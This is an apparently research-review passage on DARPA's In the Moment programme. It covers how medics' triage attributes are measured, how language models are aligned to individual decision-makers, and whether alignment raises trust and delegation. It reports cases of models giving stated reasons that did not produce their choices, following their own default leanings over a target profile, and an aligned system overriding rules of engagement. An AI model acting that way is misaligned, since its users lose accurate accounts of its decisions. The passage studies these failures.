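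The divergence also ignores how far apart two different choices are. If a medic always picks options worth 0.5, a system that always picks 0.6 and one that always picks 1 both get the maximum divergence of 1 bit, because neither ever makes her exact choice. For opinions that have a natural order, *Reward Model Perspectives* avoids this by using the Wasserstein distance, which increases with the size of the gap. Smoothing also helps because it spreads each answer over nearby values, so answers at 0.5 and 0.6 overlap if the spread is wide enough. But then the score depends partly on the width that the researchers choose.

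### Calibrating against a population

The methods described so far require someone to decide in advance what each option reveals about the person who chooses it. Cohn and colleagues came to think fixed scores based on expert judgement can introduce bias, and the scores for quality of life in particular were performing badly. They developed a method that instead learns from other people what each choice reveals. This resembles DARPA's (2022) original plan to place an algorithm's responses within a distribution of trusted humans' responses.

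A calibration group first answers two kinds of probe, simplified trade-offs and more realistic scenarios. The researchers use these answers to estimate how likely people with each level of an attribute are to make each choice. When a new person or system answers the same probes, the researchers look for the level that best fits the answers.

For example, suppose that on one probe, 90% of people who score high on value of life choose to treat the larger group, as do 60% of people who score low. On a second, harder probe, the figures are 50% and 5%. A new medic chooses the larger group both times. Assuming the two answers are independent among high scorers and among low scorers, the probability of her choices is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if she is a high scorer and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 if she is a low scorer, so they are 15 times as likely from a high scorer. The second probe contributes a factor of 10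 to this ratio, and the first contributes 1.5. A method that gave each answer one point would weight them equally.

This should get more information from a few answers. It still depends on the simplified trade-offs measuring the right thing, because the researchers use them to identify who in the population scores high. It also depends on who is in the population, since a probe that distinguishes well among civilians might not do so among combat medics.

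Cohn and colleagues report that calibration gave more accurate profiles, but they did not compare the profiles with any independent measure of the participants' attributes. Their evidence is that the recalculated alignment scores predicted trust better, in data they had already analysed another way. Because they developed calibration after the earlier results were disappointing, it needs to be tested on new participants.

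### Are the attributes stable?

A profile is useful only if the person's tendencies last longer than the test. One of Cohn and colleagues' founding principles is that attributes are stable traits. Their example is a medic who cares about saving the most lives. She may first treat the patients with the best odds, then turn to the critical ones once enough people are safe. In their view, her attribute stays the same even though her behaviour changes.

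That is reasonable in this case, but it makes the principle hard to test, because if every change in behaviour can count as the same attribute in a new context, no result could show that the attribute had changed. To test it, researchers would have to state beforehand which contexts should change her choices and in which direction. A simpler check is to give the same people equivalent probes some weeks apart and compare the profiles. Cohn and colleagues report no such test and list changes over time as future research.

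The first study by Cohn and colleagues offers a little evidence that a person's way of deciding can be measured. Ten participants, including medical professionals and laypeople, worked through three triage scenarios, which produced 28 probe responses. Experts scored the responses on willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority given to quality of life, and priority given to the success of the mission. The responses formed clusters, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that the method could capture individual decision styles systematically.

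This seems to be the same pilot that Phillips and colleagues describe in more detail, since the number of participants, the scenarios and the adviser all match. If so, it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the ten participants had no medical training. Each of the 28 responses was a run-through of a whole scenario, with nine participants completing three each and a nurse completing one. One author assigned all the scores. Phillips and colleagues write that the findings are very unlikely to generalise and that a proper replication would need several raters.

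Clusters of responses do not show that people have lasting styles of deciding. That would require each person's responses to resemble one another more than they resemble other people's, and Phillips and colleagues did not analyse variation within each person. Their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate, although these figures are synthetic approximations of the real data. About half of the variation in scores for denying care and for quality of life was between the same person's scores on different scenarios, compared with about a third for mission success. Some of this variation may come from the scenarios, which ranged from two casualties to six, or from the scorer. Still, a person's score on one scenario would have been a poor guide to their score on the next.

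Better evidence comes from outside the programme. The kidney allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues suggests that moral preferences can be fairly stable over two weeks, though some participants in the related interviews changed their minds on reflection. Neither finding shows whether a combat medic's profile would still describe her a year later or after her first mass-casualty event.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

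A person who answers consistently may still act differently in practice. Phillips and colleagues warn that people choosing from menus in a written scenario are likely to decide differently from people giving treatment in real time. Real stakes can also change choices, as they did in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment.

A profile can still be useful despite such a shift. If danger makes every medic more cautious by the same amount, a written test will still show who is more cautious than whom. But a system that copies a medic's written answers will make bolder choices than that medic would in danger.

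The programme tested this in virtual reality, where participants move around and treat casualties in any order instead of picking from a list. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute assessment predicted behaviour in this open setting. They list effects on the order of treatment, proximity, evacuation decisions, how participants tagged casualties by urgency, and how they responded to a threat introduced during the exercise.

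This is the right kind of test, and a clear success would be the best support yet for the method. But McVay and colleagues give no effect sizes or significance levels for any of the five effects, and they do not say which attribute predicted which effect. This matters because a high score for personal safety should predict how a medic responds to a threat, but not whether she treats her own unit first. If the researchers compared each of four attributes with each of five kinds of behaviour, they made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance alone. Personal safety is also the hardest attribute to test in virtual reality, because participants know that nobody can shoot them.

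## How is an AI system made to decide as a particular person would?

To make an AI system decide as a particular person would, engineers can describe her attributes to a language model, have the model rate the options and use a formula to choose based on the ratings, lead the model through structured steps, or adapt past decisions by people like her. In tests, these systems usually match the target person better than the same model does when it isn't given a target. But accuracy varies widely between attributes, and most tests compare a system's choices with labels assigned by researchers rather than a real person's choices.

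To see how the methods differ, suppose a medic reaches a road accident and can treat either a pedestrian or the driver who caused it. Their injuries are equally serious, but the result of treating the pedestrian is slightly easier to predict. The medic cares little about blame and dislikes risk, so her profile is 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for risk aversion, on scales from 0 to 1.

### Describing the person to a language model

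The simplest method is to put a description of the target in the model's instructions. Hu and colleagues tested this on their 62 triage scenarios, which cover six attributes:

- protocol focus, which means following rules even when an exception seems sensible
- fairness
- risk aversion
- continuing care, which means staying with the current patient
- moral desert, which closely resembles merit focus
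- utilitarianism, which here means trying to save the most people

For each attribute, the instructions gave a definition and described how someone with a high or low level of it would behave.

Hu and colleagues pooled several answers to even out differences between runs. A majority vote of five answers worked no better than a single answer, but also asking the model to play the opposite kind of person helped. They collected five answers with the target description and five with the opposite description, then counted each of the first five as a vote for the option it chose and each of the second five as a vote against the option it chose.

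Suppose that, in the accident, the low-merit description produces two answers for the driver and three for the pedestrian, while the high-merit description produces five for the pedestrian. A simple vote on the low-merit answers would choose the pedestrian. Subtracting the high-merit counts instead gives the driver 2 − 0 = 2 and the pedestrian 3 − 5 = −2, so the system treats the driver. The subtraction removes the model's tendency to choose the pedestrian under either description. But when the description has almost no effect, one stray answer can decide the case.

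With a single answer, the Llama 2 13B model matched high targets 79.6% of the time and low targets 76.1%. Pooling ten answers raised these figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon 7B ended up at 46.5% and 48.9%, about the same as guessing. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method also handled only one attribute at a time, set to either "high" or "low", so it could not weigh the medic's 0.2 for merit focus against her 0.8 for risk aversion.

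### Rating the options and measuring distance

A later method uses the language model to rate the options and leaves the choice to a formula. Its developers call it regression, because the model predicts numbers. As *Steerable Pluralism* describes it, the system works in four steps:

1. For each attribute, it gives the model a definition, the scenario, all the options and five similar scenarios with their scores.
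2. The model writes a short reason and rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute.
3. A formula measures the distance between each option's ratings and the person's profile.
4. The system picks the nearest option.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

distance = √((option's merit − target merit)² + (option's risk aversion − target risk aversion)²)

Suppose the model rates option A, treating the pedestrian, at 0.9 for merit and 0.7 for risk aversion. It rates option B, treating the driver, at 0.3 and 0.6. The medic's target is (0.2, 0.8), so the distances are:

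- Option A: √(0.7² + 0.1²) = √0.50 ≈ 0.71
- Option B: √(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

The system picks B and treats the driver. The ratings describe the options rather than the medic, so the system can reuse them for anyone. For a colleague with a merit focus of 0.9 and the same risk aversion, the distances would be 0.10 and 0.63, and the system would treat the pedestrian.

This formula treats the two attributes as equally important. *Steerable Pluralism* leaves unequal weights to future work, but according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), its newer algorithms predict how relevant each attribute is to the decision. One simple way to use such a prediction is to multiply each squared difference by a weight. The options in the accident differ much more on merit than on risk aversion, so the choice changes only if merit's weight is less than one sixteenth of risk aversion's.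 With weights of 0.05 and 1, the distances are:

- Option A: √(0.05 × 0.49 + 0.01) ≈ 0.19
- Option B: √(0.05 × 0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.20

The system now treats the pedestrian. A very low weight on blame might be sensible if the only evidence of it were a bystander's guess, but medics disagree about how much blame matters in a given case. If the language model decides this, its own leanings can override an accurate profile.

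*Steerable Pluralism* tested the method on moral questions from an online forum, with answers labelled for six values such as care and loyalty, and on chatbot answers labelled for five qualities such as helpfulness, but not on triage. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, regression was right 58.9% of the time on the moral questions and 68.4% on the chatbot answers, compared with 54.8% and 57.2% for a description in the instructions. Guessing would get about half right, so regression was better than guessing but still made many mistakes. This is probably partly because many targets fall almost midway between two answers, where a small rating error changes the choice.

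In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues applied regression to the In the Moment programme's scenarios. They report that alignment scores improved by an average of 31% over a baseline system. Their score uses only the average attribute value of the system's choices, so it does not show how much those choices vary.

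A more practical problem is that the distance formula takes no account of rules. In one of their examples, a medic must choose between treating a soldier from her own unit and an enemy fighter, and the rules of engagement require neutrality between Americans and non-Americans. The baseline system cited the rules and chose the enemy. The aligned system, with a target of 90 out of 100 for favouring one's own group, chose the soldier because that option's rating was closer to 90. Engineers would need to remove forbidden options or reasons before applying the formula.

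### Leading the model through a decision

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the decision into steps. The model first lists the relevant facts about each option, such as the injuries and who caused the accident. It then weights each fact by its importance to the target and discards those with low weights (below 0.3 in the triage tests). It turns the remaining facts into numbers and adds them up to give each option a total value, or utility. Finally, it picks the option with the highest utility and writes an explanation.

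Suppose the model gives blame a weight of 0.1, because the medic cares little about it, and predictability a weight of 0.9. Blame's weight falls below the cutoff, so the system ignores it. If the pedestrian scores 0.7 for predictability and the driver 0.6, their utilities are 0.63 and 0.54, so the system treats the pedestrian. With equal weights, the distance formula chose the driver for the same medic.

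In this case, the model treats the medic's low score for merit focus as indifference to blame, while the distance formula treats it as a preference for options with low merit ratings. If the medic is indifferent, she would want the pedestrian treated, since predictability is the only other difference. The system therefore needs accurate scores for her attributes and also has to interpret them as she would.

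Chen and colleagues tested their method on 200 triage scenarios, made by revising and expanding Hu and colleagues' dataset. They write that the original dataset was small and had frequent alignment errors, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on its accuracy figures. With GPT-4o, the method matched high targets 90.5% of the time and low targets 68.0%, compared with 89.0% and 49.5% for a majority vote of three answers. The method helped much less with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 52.7% on low targets but fell from 90.5% to 76.2% on high targets, so the average barely changed.

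The method's accuracy depends heavily on which model does the later steps. When Chen and colleagues used the small Qwen 7B model throughout, average accuracy was 68.4%. Giving only the later steps to GPT-4o raised it to 76.5%, and having GPT-4o collect the facts as well raised it to 79.3%. Chen and colleagues emphasise collecting the facts, but weighing them seems harder, since accuracy rose most when GPT-4o took over the later steps. Their human reviewers also found the most errors in the step that weights and discards facts.

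### Adapting past decisions

Case-based reasoning starts with decisions that people have already made. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, by Rauch, Addison and colleagues, describes one such system, built for the In the Moment program. It finds past cases that resemble the new one, identifies the differences and adapts the earlier decision. It also simulates the possible results of each action and applies rules of thumb. It then uses the attributes of the person it is imitating to estimate which of these analyses would matter to them.

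For the accident, the system might find a case in which a similar medic treated a gunman before his victim because the gunman was losing blood faster. Copying that choice would mean treating the driver, who, like the gunman, was to blame. But the driver isn't losing blood faster than the pedestrian, so the medic's reason doesn't apply. To adapt the case well, the system would keep the principle that medical considerations outweigh blame and choose to treat the pedestrian, whose outcome is more predictable.

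A medic can check such a decision by looking at the precedent. However, deciding which cases are similar already involves a judgement about what matters. A search for cases with similar injuries may find different precedents than a search for cases with similar blame. Rauch and colleagues describe the design but report no accuracy figures, so the design is hard to compare with the other methods.

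The method also needs a large number of past decisions, but few people have recorded many triage choices. *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation* (2024) generates artificial cases from two military triage datasets to make up for this shortage. These should help the system find closer matches, but an artificial case is useful only if the person would have made the decision attached to it.

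### How well do the systems match?

*ALIGN* compares several systems on Hu and colleagues' original scenarios. It tests each scenario once with a high target and once with a low one, so a model given no target scores about 50%. The table shows the accuracy of four language models given the target in their instructions, and of the largest version of Kaleido, a model that estimates whether an action supports or opposes a given value.

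| Attribute (number of scenarios) | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B | Kaleido |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing care (12) | 87.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Fairness (6) | 75.0% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Moral desert (12) | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Protocol focus (3) | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Risk aversion (8) | 56.3% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
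| Utilitarianism (21) | 64.3% | 69.0% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| Average | 75.0% | 65.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 82.6% |

Kaleido had the best average but did no better than chance on fairness. Llama 8B did no better than chance on risk aversion, while Qwen 32B was right 87.5% of the time. So a commander who finds that a system matches her on one attribute can't assume it matches her on the others. Some of the variation is noise, since protocol focus has only three scenarios and a single mistake lowers a score by 17 percentage points. Kaleido's lead may not hold in other tests, because in *Steerable Pluralism* it was only slightly better than guessing.

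Describing a demographic group worked less well than describing values. On public opinion questions, telling Llama 70B to answer like someone from a certain region, education level or income group raised its average accuracy only from 58.6% to 58.8%.

The In the Moment programme has tested systems against the profiles of real people. McVay and colleagues report that aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than baseline systems on all four attributes tested: merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay. The aligned systems also did better on four-attribute profiles taken from actual participants, which is important because a real person has all of these attributes at once. The advantage held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

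Beating the baseline is a fairly easy test, though, because the baseline uses no information about the person. The majority choice, or a system set to another participant's profile, would be a harder comparison. A better match on attributes also doesn't show how often the system and the person would choose the same patient.

Kohane (2024) compared models' choices directly with his own in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*. For each of 200 invented pairs of patients, he chose which one a clinician should see first. Three models then judged the same pairs, three times each, and did so again after seeing his choices in 100 other pairs. He measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

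| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Kohane, before examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with Kohane, after examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between a model's own runs, before | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Agreement between a model's own runs, after | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Alignment Compliance Index | 0.42 | −0.34 | −0.37 |

The examples made two of the three models agree with him less. Kohane's index adds the change in agreement with the person to the change in the model's consistency:

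index = (agreement after − agreement before) + λ × (consistency after − consistency before)

Kohane set λ to 1, so changes in agreement and consistency count equally. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from consistency. In another test, he told the models to favour the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life. GPT-4o's agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but it still scored 1.07 on the index because its three runs became identical. A high index can therefore mean that a model has become more consistent while agreeing less with the person it is supposed to match.

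Kohane warns against using this small study to rank the models, and some of the disagreement may come from his own inconsistency, since he judged each pair only once. But *Steerable Pluralism* also found that examples of correct choices did little to help a system that chose directly, though examples with scores helped the regression system rate options. A choice shows which patient someone preferred but not why, and a model may infer the wrong reason.

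### Default leanings and wording

A language model has priorities of its own even when it isn't given a person's to follow. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the priorities of language models and 25 physicians from their choices in 50 clinical cases, and found distinct profiles in both groups. For 14 of the physicians, however, the differences between priorities were too small to distinguish from equal weighting with only 50 cases. A system meant to decide as a particular person would has to override the model's priorities whenever they differ from that person's.

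Larger models may have stronger leanings. In Chen and colleagues' tests without a target, Qwen 7B chose the option labelled "high" 61% of the time, Qwen 14B 82% and GPT-4o 85.5%. Instructing GPT-4o to aim for the low level raised its accuracy on low targets only from 14.5% to 22%. DecisionFlow reduced the accuracy gap between high and low targets to 22.5 percentage points. Regression, by contrast, is similarly accurate at both extremes, according to *Steerable Pluralism*. This is probably because the model only has to recognise what an option expresses, not choose an option it would normally reject.

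Default leanings can also make a system look better aligned than it is. In a simpler test by Kohane, with patients from groups of clearly different severity, Claude agreed with him perfectly without any examples. When he changed the standard to put patients with eye pain first, agreement fell to 0.31, and 81 example pairs did not improve it. The original match evidently came from Claude's existing priorities, so it did not show that anyone could steer the model.

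Small changes in wording or format can affect the result too. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that models chose more consistently between pairs of patients when the instructions asked for a brief explanation with the decision. Hu and colleagues suspect that Falcon did badly partly because of how it handled the part of the instructions describing the attribute. Engineers can test for this by rewording the same case. If the system switches from the driver to the pedestrian when "merit" becomes "blame", it is responding to the wording as well as to the medic's profile.

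Most of these accuracy figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models are far more capable and may follow a profile better, but the results for Qwen and GPT-4o suggest that greater capability alone won't remove default leanings.

### Do the stated reasons explain the choice?

Most of these systems give reasons, which a medic could use to check whether the system decides as she would. But a language model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on decisions about responding to a cyberattack on a hospital. It compared the attribute that the model named as most important with the one that best accounted for its choice, according to a statistical model of its behaviour. The two attributes matched 64% of the time. That is much better than guessing among six attributes, but if the statistical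 model was right, the stated reason was still wrong in about a third of cases.

An example from Hu and colleagues shows that a system can match its target for the wrong reason. A medic with an inexperienced assistant has six patients. She can treat three herself and leave three to the assistant, or they can treat all six together. The first plan gives three patients a high chance of survival and three a low one, while the second gives everyone a moderate chance. If those chances are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, both plans save 3.6 people on average. The number of survivors varies less under the first plan, with a variance of 0.90 compared with 1.44, so a risk-averse medic should prefer it. Llama 2 matched its target by picking the first plan, but its explanation was that treating everyone together would lower the overall survival rate.

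Pooling answers makes the explanation even less reliable. Hu and colleagues' system showed the reasoning from one randomly selected answer that agreed with the final choice. But the choice came from all ten answers, including five the model gave while playing the opposite kind of person, so no single answer's reasoning could fully explain it.

Structured methods reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In one of Chen and colleagues' error cases, the model calculated utilities of 1.26 and 1.17 for two options, then chose the one with 1.17. Regression avoids that mistake because it uses ordinary arithmetic to make the final choice. A medic can check the distances herself and see that the driver's ratings were closer to her profile. But she can't be sure why the model gave the pedestrian 0.9 for merit, because the reason it wrote before the rating may not have produced the number.

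## Do people trust and delegate more to an AI that decides as they would?

People tend to give higher trust ratings to a decision-maker that chooses as they would. In one military study, they picked a system aligned with their own choices over a baseline system 85% of the time. But the effect on ratings is modest, and an early test found no significant one. The experiments on matched attributes don't show that people would rather hand a contested decision to an aligned system than make it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from teams that DARPA paid to develop the approach.

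### Partners with the same goals

In the Arizona State University master's thesis *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) asked 132 people to imagine being primary care doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had a score from 1 to 5 for profit, for the relationship that treatment would build, and for severity. Lee told them to get the highest total while keeping the relationship points at least 10 above the profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for each point short of that margin.

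After choosing their patients, participants learned about a partner, described as either human or automated, who had supposedly done the same task. They saw the partner's point totals but not which patients it had picked, and could keep their own selection or take the partner's. Of the 66 people whose partner followed both instructions, 39 took its selection, compared with none of the 66 whose partner ignored the 10-point margin.

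This very large effect may not be due to alignment alone, because the misaligned partner's answer was also worse. Its total was just as high, but anyone who accepted it would have incurred the penalty. We can't learn much about contested decisions from people rejecting a wrong answer.

"Aligned" here also meant aligned with the instructions, not with the participant. Lee found that 42 of the 132 people followed their own goals. Of these, 38 put severity first, and several said that a doctor should always do so. An "aligned" partner did not share these people's priorities, which may partly explain why 27 of the 66 people with such a partner kept their own selection. Lee suggests that future studies match the partner to each participant's actual goals, which is roughly what the In the Moment programme tries to do.

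The partner's label may have mattered too. Among people with aligned partners, 24 took the answer of a partner labeled "human" and 15 took the answer of one labeled "automated". Lee reports no significant difference, but the test compared 24 with 15 and left out everyone who did not delegate. If each group had 33 people, the rates were 73% and 45%, and a standard test that includes everyone shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

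Some people also delegated for reasons unrelated to trust. Five of the ten participants who had already reached the same score as their aligned partner still took its answer, though doing so gained them nothing. In interviews, some participants said they had accepted a human partner's answer to protect the partner's feelings or help the partner's career. The experiment also measured something closer to reliance than to delegation, because everyone had finished the task before choosing, whereas a medic who delegates triage usually does so to avoid working out the answer herself.

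### The programme's first tests

In 2022, DARPA planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human professional, without saying which was which. It would then ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

Cohn and colleagues ran the programme's first structured experiment on alignment and trust, called the Dry Run Evaluation. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. The researchers used triage scenarios in text and virtual reality to profile each participant on value of life and quality of life. The AI systems made decisions in the style of 14–16 target profiles. After each block of scenarios, participants rated how much they trusted the decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate to it.

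Alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. This is weak evidence that alignment has no effect, because the study was small and the profiles were rough. A later study found a correlation of .22 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). With a single rating from each of 32 people, researchers would detect a true correlation of that size less than a quarter of the time. Repeated ratings improve the odds, but researchers could still easily miss a modest effect.

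In their next experiment, Study 3, Cohn and colleagues cut the number of probes in each scenario to six, added injury severity scores, and showed participants the options each system had turned down as well as the ones it chose. This time, participants were more likely to trust and delegate to systems that matched them on value of life. The results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent.

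It isn't clear which change made the difference. Showing the rejected options probably helped, because participants could see at once whether the system had chosen as they would have. If so, the result is less surprising, since most people presumably think better of a choice they would have made themselves. But ratings of past choices can't establish whether a system that agreed with a medic on six probes would agree with her on the next sixty, which she would want to know before delegating future decisions to it in the field.

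### Rescoring after the results

After seeing the weak results for quality of life, Cohn and colleagues developed the calibration method, which uses other people's answers to learn what each choice reveals. They recalculated the alignment scores from Study 3 with this method and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

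Better scoring might uncover a real effect, because random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. Suppose the true correlation between alignment and trust is .40, but only 30% of the variation in the alignment scores reflects real differences. The researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of .40 × √0.3, or about .22. If calibration removed some of the random error, the observed correlation should rise.

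The researchers already knew which result had disappointed them when they revised their scoring method. People in that position may, in good faith, stop revising when the answer looks right. Cohn and colleagues cite the better prediction of trust as a reason to believe in the new method, so that prediction can't also be an independent test of it. They report only one revised method, which is better than trying a dozen and reporting the best. Still, the value-of-life result is preliminary support for the programme's idea, and the quality-of-life result is only a hypothesis.

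### What the blind presentation rules out

Participants in these experiments did not know whether a decision-maker was a person or an AI system. They saw its decisions, but no alignment score or explanation. So they can't have favoured the aligned system because they liked AI, admired its developer or found its explanation persuasive.

In practice, though, people will usually know that they are delegating to an AI. Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's trust in AI verdicts in morally charged settings, and their willingness to act on them, depended on how well the setting fitted their existing moral and political beliefs and on how positive they felt about AI in general. A medic who dislikes AI might therefore rate an aligned system highly when she doesn't know it is an AI, but refuse to use it when she does. Lee's results also suggest that the label matters, although Hüholt and Szech found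 the opposite preference, with more people delegating to an AI than to a human.

Trust ratings can vary for reasons other than alignment. Some people give every system high ratings, and some systems make decisions that nearly everyone prefers. Cohn and colleagues write that they could attribute any variation in trust to alignment because the labels were blind and everyone saw the same scenarios, but those controls don't rule out either of these other causes.

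The second possibility could make alignment appear to raise trust when it doesn't. For example, 80 of 100 medics might give high priority to saving the most lives and 20 might give it low priority. All 100 might rate a system that saves the most lives at 4 out of 5 and a system that doesn't at 3. Systems that match the medic's own priorities would then get 80 fours and 20 threes, an average of 3.8, while mismatched systems would get 80 threes and 20 fours, an average of 3.2. Alignment would seem to raise trust by 0.6 points, even though no medic's rating depends on her own priorities.

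This is a real possibility in Study 3, because the severity scores would have helped participants see which choice was likely to save more people. Researchers can check for it by analyzing the 20 medics separately. If matching matters, those medics should prefer the system that gives low priority to saving the most lives. Cohn and colleagues do not report this check.

They also treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness. But these experiments measured only whether people felt trust, not whether that trust was warranted. If a medic tended to neglect patients with severe disabilities, a system could raise its score by neglecting them too. Cohn and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend that medical doctrine limit how far a system can follow one person.

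### More attributes and more realistic scenarios

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, covers more attributes and reports two studies. In the first, people considered a mass-casualty scenario, and a closer match between decision-makers predicted more trust across six attributes. The second made the scenario more medically realistic and added two types of AI algorithm. A closer match again predicted more trust, and it also predicted willingness to use the AI.

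The success with six attributes makes it less likely that the effect is limited to value of life. The first study's result also suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. People may trust any decision-maker who seems to share their priorities, as the theory of salient value similarity predicts. That would help the programme, because engineers would be drawing on an ordinary human tendency, but the same tendency can lead people to trust a like-minded person who is bad at the job.

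The article followed a four-page conference paper from May 2025, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can use a proof of concept to detect a link between alignment and trust, but they need larger studies to determine how strong the link is or who it holds for.

### The study of 64 military medical staff

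The most informative figures come from a study that McVay and colleagues presented in undated slides. No full paper seems to have followed, so some important details of the method are missing.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Fifty-two were combat medics, and the rest were mostly nurses, emergency medical technicians and physician assistants. The analysis covers only 64 of them, with no explanation for the other 11. This is still a much better sample for the purpose than students or online volunteers, because these people might actually use such a system.

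Each participant completed an assessment of the four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay. The researchers then picked the target profiles closest to and furthest from that person. Participants saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned system and a baseline system, and rated their trust in each. McVay and colleagues don't say whether participants knew that the decision-makers were AI systems. They also don't list a human professional among the decision-makers, although DARPA had originally planned to include one.

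| Test | People | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute | 63 | 189 ratings | Correlation with alignment of .22 (p = .002) |
| Trust, several attributes | 64 | 256 ratings | Correlation with alignment of .23 (p < .001) |
| Choice between aligned and baseline systems | 64 | 256 choices | Aligned system chosen 85% of the time; odds ratio for alignment of 2.75 (p < .001) |

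Each p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. These values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the effect is large.

### How much does alignment affect trust?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of .22 therefore means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² = 0.048). The rest comes from other sources, such as how trusting each person is, how good the decisions looked, and noise.

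If two ratings are picked at random, the one for the better-aligned system will be higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference. This assumes that alignment and ratings both follow bell curves. If the 189 ratings are treated as independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .08 to .35.

Alignment may still matter to people, however, because some medics rate everything high and others rate everything low, and these differences can hide a preference that all of them share. For example, suppose every medic rates the aligned system half a point above the baseline, while the medics' average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The correlation between alignment and trust across the pooled ratings is then only about .22, even though every medic prefers the aligned system.

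This may explain how the correlation can be .22 when the forced choices show an 85% preference. When a medic compares two systems directly, her choice doesn't depend on how generously she rates systems in general.

However, the design probably made the correlation larger than it would be in ordinary use. McVay and colleagues deliberately included the best and the worst match for each person, so alignment varied widely. If a commander were choosing between systems that all matched her fairly well, alignment would vary less and would probably be a weaker predictor of which one she would trust.

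### What does the 85% mean?

The preference for the aligned system is well above the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is only about 9 percentage points, even if we cautiously count each person's four choices as one. But people had to choose between two systems and could not say that they would rather decide for themselves, ask a colleague or use neither.

The option to keep the decision matters because many people take it. Most people did so in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments, and in Lee's experiment 27 of the 66 people with a supposedly aligned partner kept their own answer. A medic who would never let a machine choose between two casualties can still prefer one machine to another. McVay and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about which system to offer people, but not about whether they would want to use it.

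The odds ratio is harder to interpret because McVay and colleagues don't state the unit of alignment. The odds of choosing the aligned system multiply by 2.75 for each extra unit. If the unit is one standard deviation, the effect is substantial. An increase of one unit would raise a medic's chance of choosing the aligned system from 50% to 73%. If the unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 would raise that chance only from 50% to about 52.5%.

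Beating the baseline system is also a fairly easy test, whether the measure is people's choices or alignment scores. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline systems was greater than the variation in people's attribute scores. If this means that the baseline was further from the medics than they were from one another, a system set to a typical medic's profile might have beaten it too. That system would take much less work to set up, since nobody would need to measure each user.

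If a medic still usually chose the system matched to her over one set to a colleague's profile or the group's average, that would show that individual matching adds something. The trust experiment didn't test this, because researchers picked the misaligned system to be as unlike her as possible.

### The programme's targets

The programme's numerical goal is easy to misread. Kitware, one of the contractors that build the algorithms, says the second phase aims to raise delegation preference from 60% to 85% "for aligned decision-makers compared to baseline systems". But in a January 2026 article, Kitware describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI.

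The first description is almost certainly right. It fits both DARPA's plan to ask people which decision-maker they would delegate to and the forced choices McVay and colleagues used. If so, 60% is not very ambitious, because people with no preference would choose the aligned system half the time.

The difference between the two descriptions is large. If medics face 100 triage decisions, delegate 20, and give 17 of those to the aligned system and 3 to the baseline, the aligned system reaches the 85% target even though the medics made 80 of the decisions themselves. The system could also meet the target with medics who would delegate nothing in practice, if the experiment records only which of the two systems they prefer.

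None of these experiments measures what share of real decisions people would delegate. The casualties were imaginary, and nobody was held responsible for a death. Hüholt and Szech found that real stakes made people delegate more to an AI and less to a human, so it isn't safe to assume that hypothetical choices consistently overstate or understate how much people would delegate.

### Have independent researchers repeated the results?

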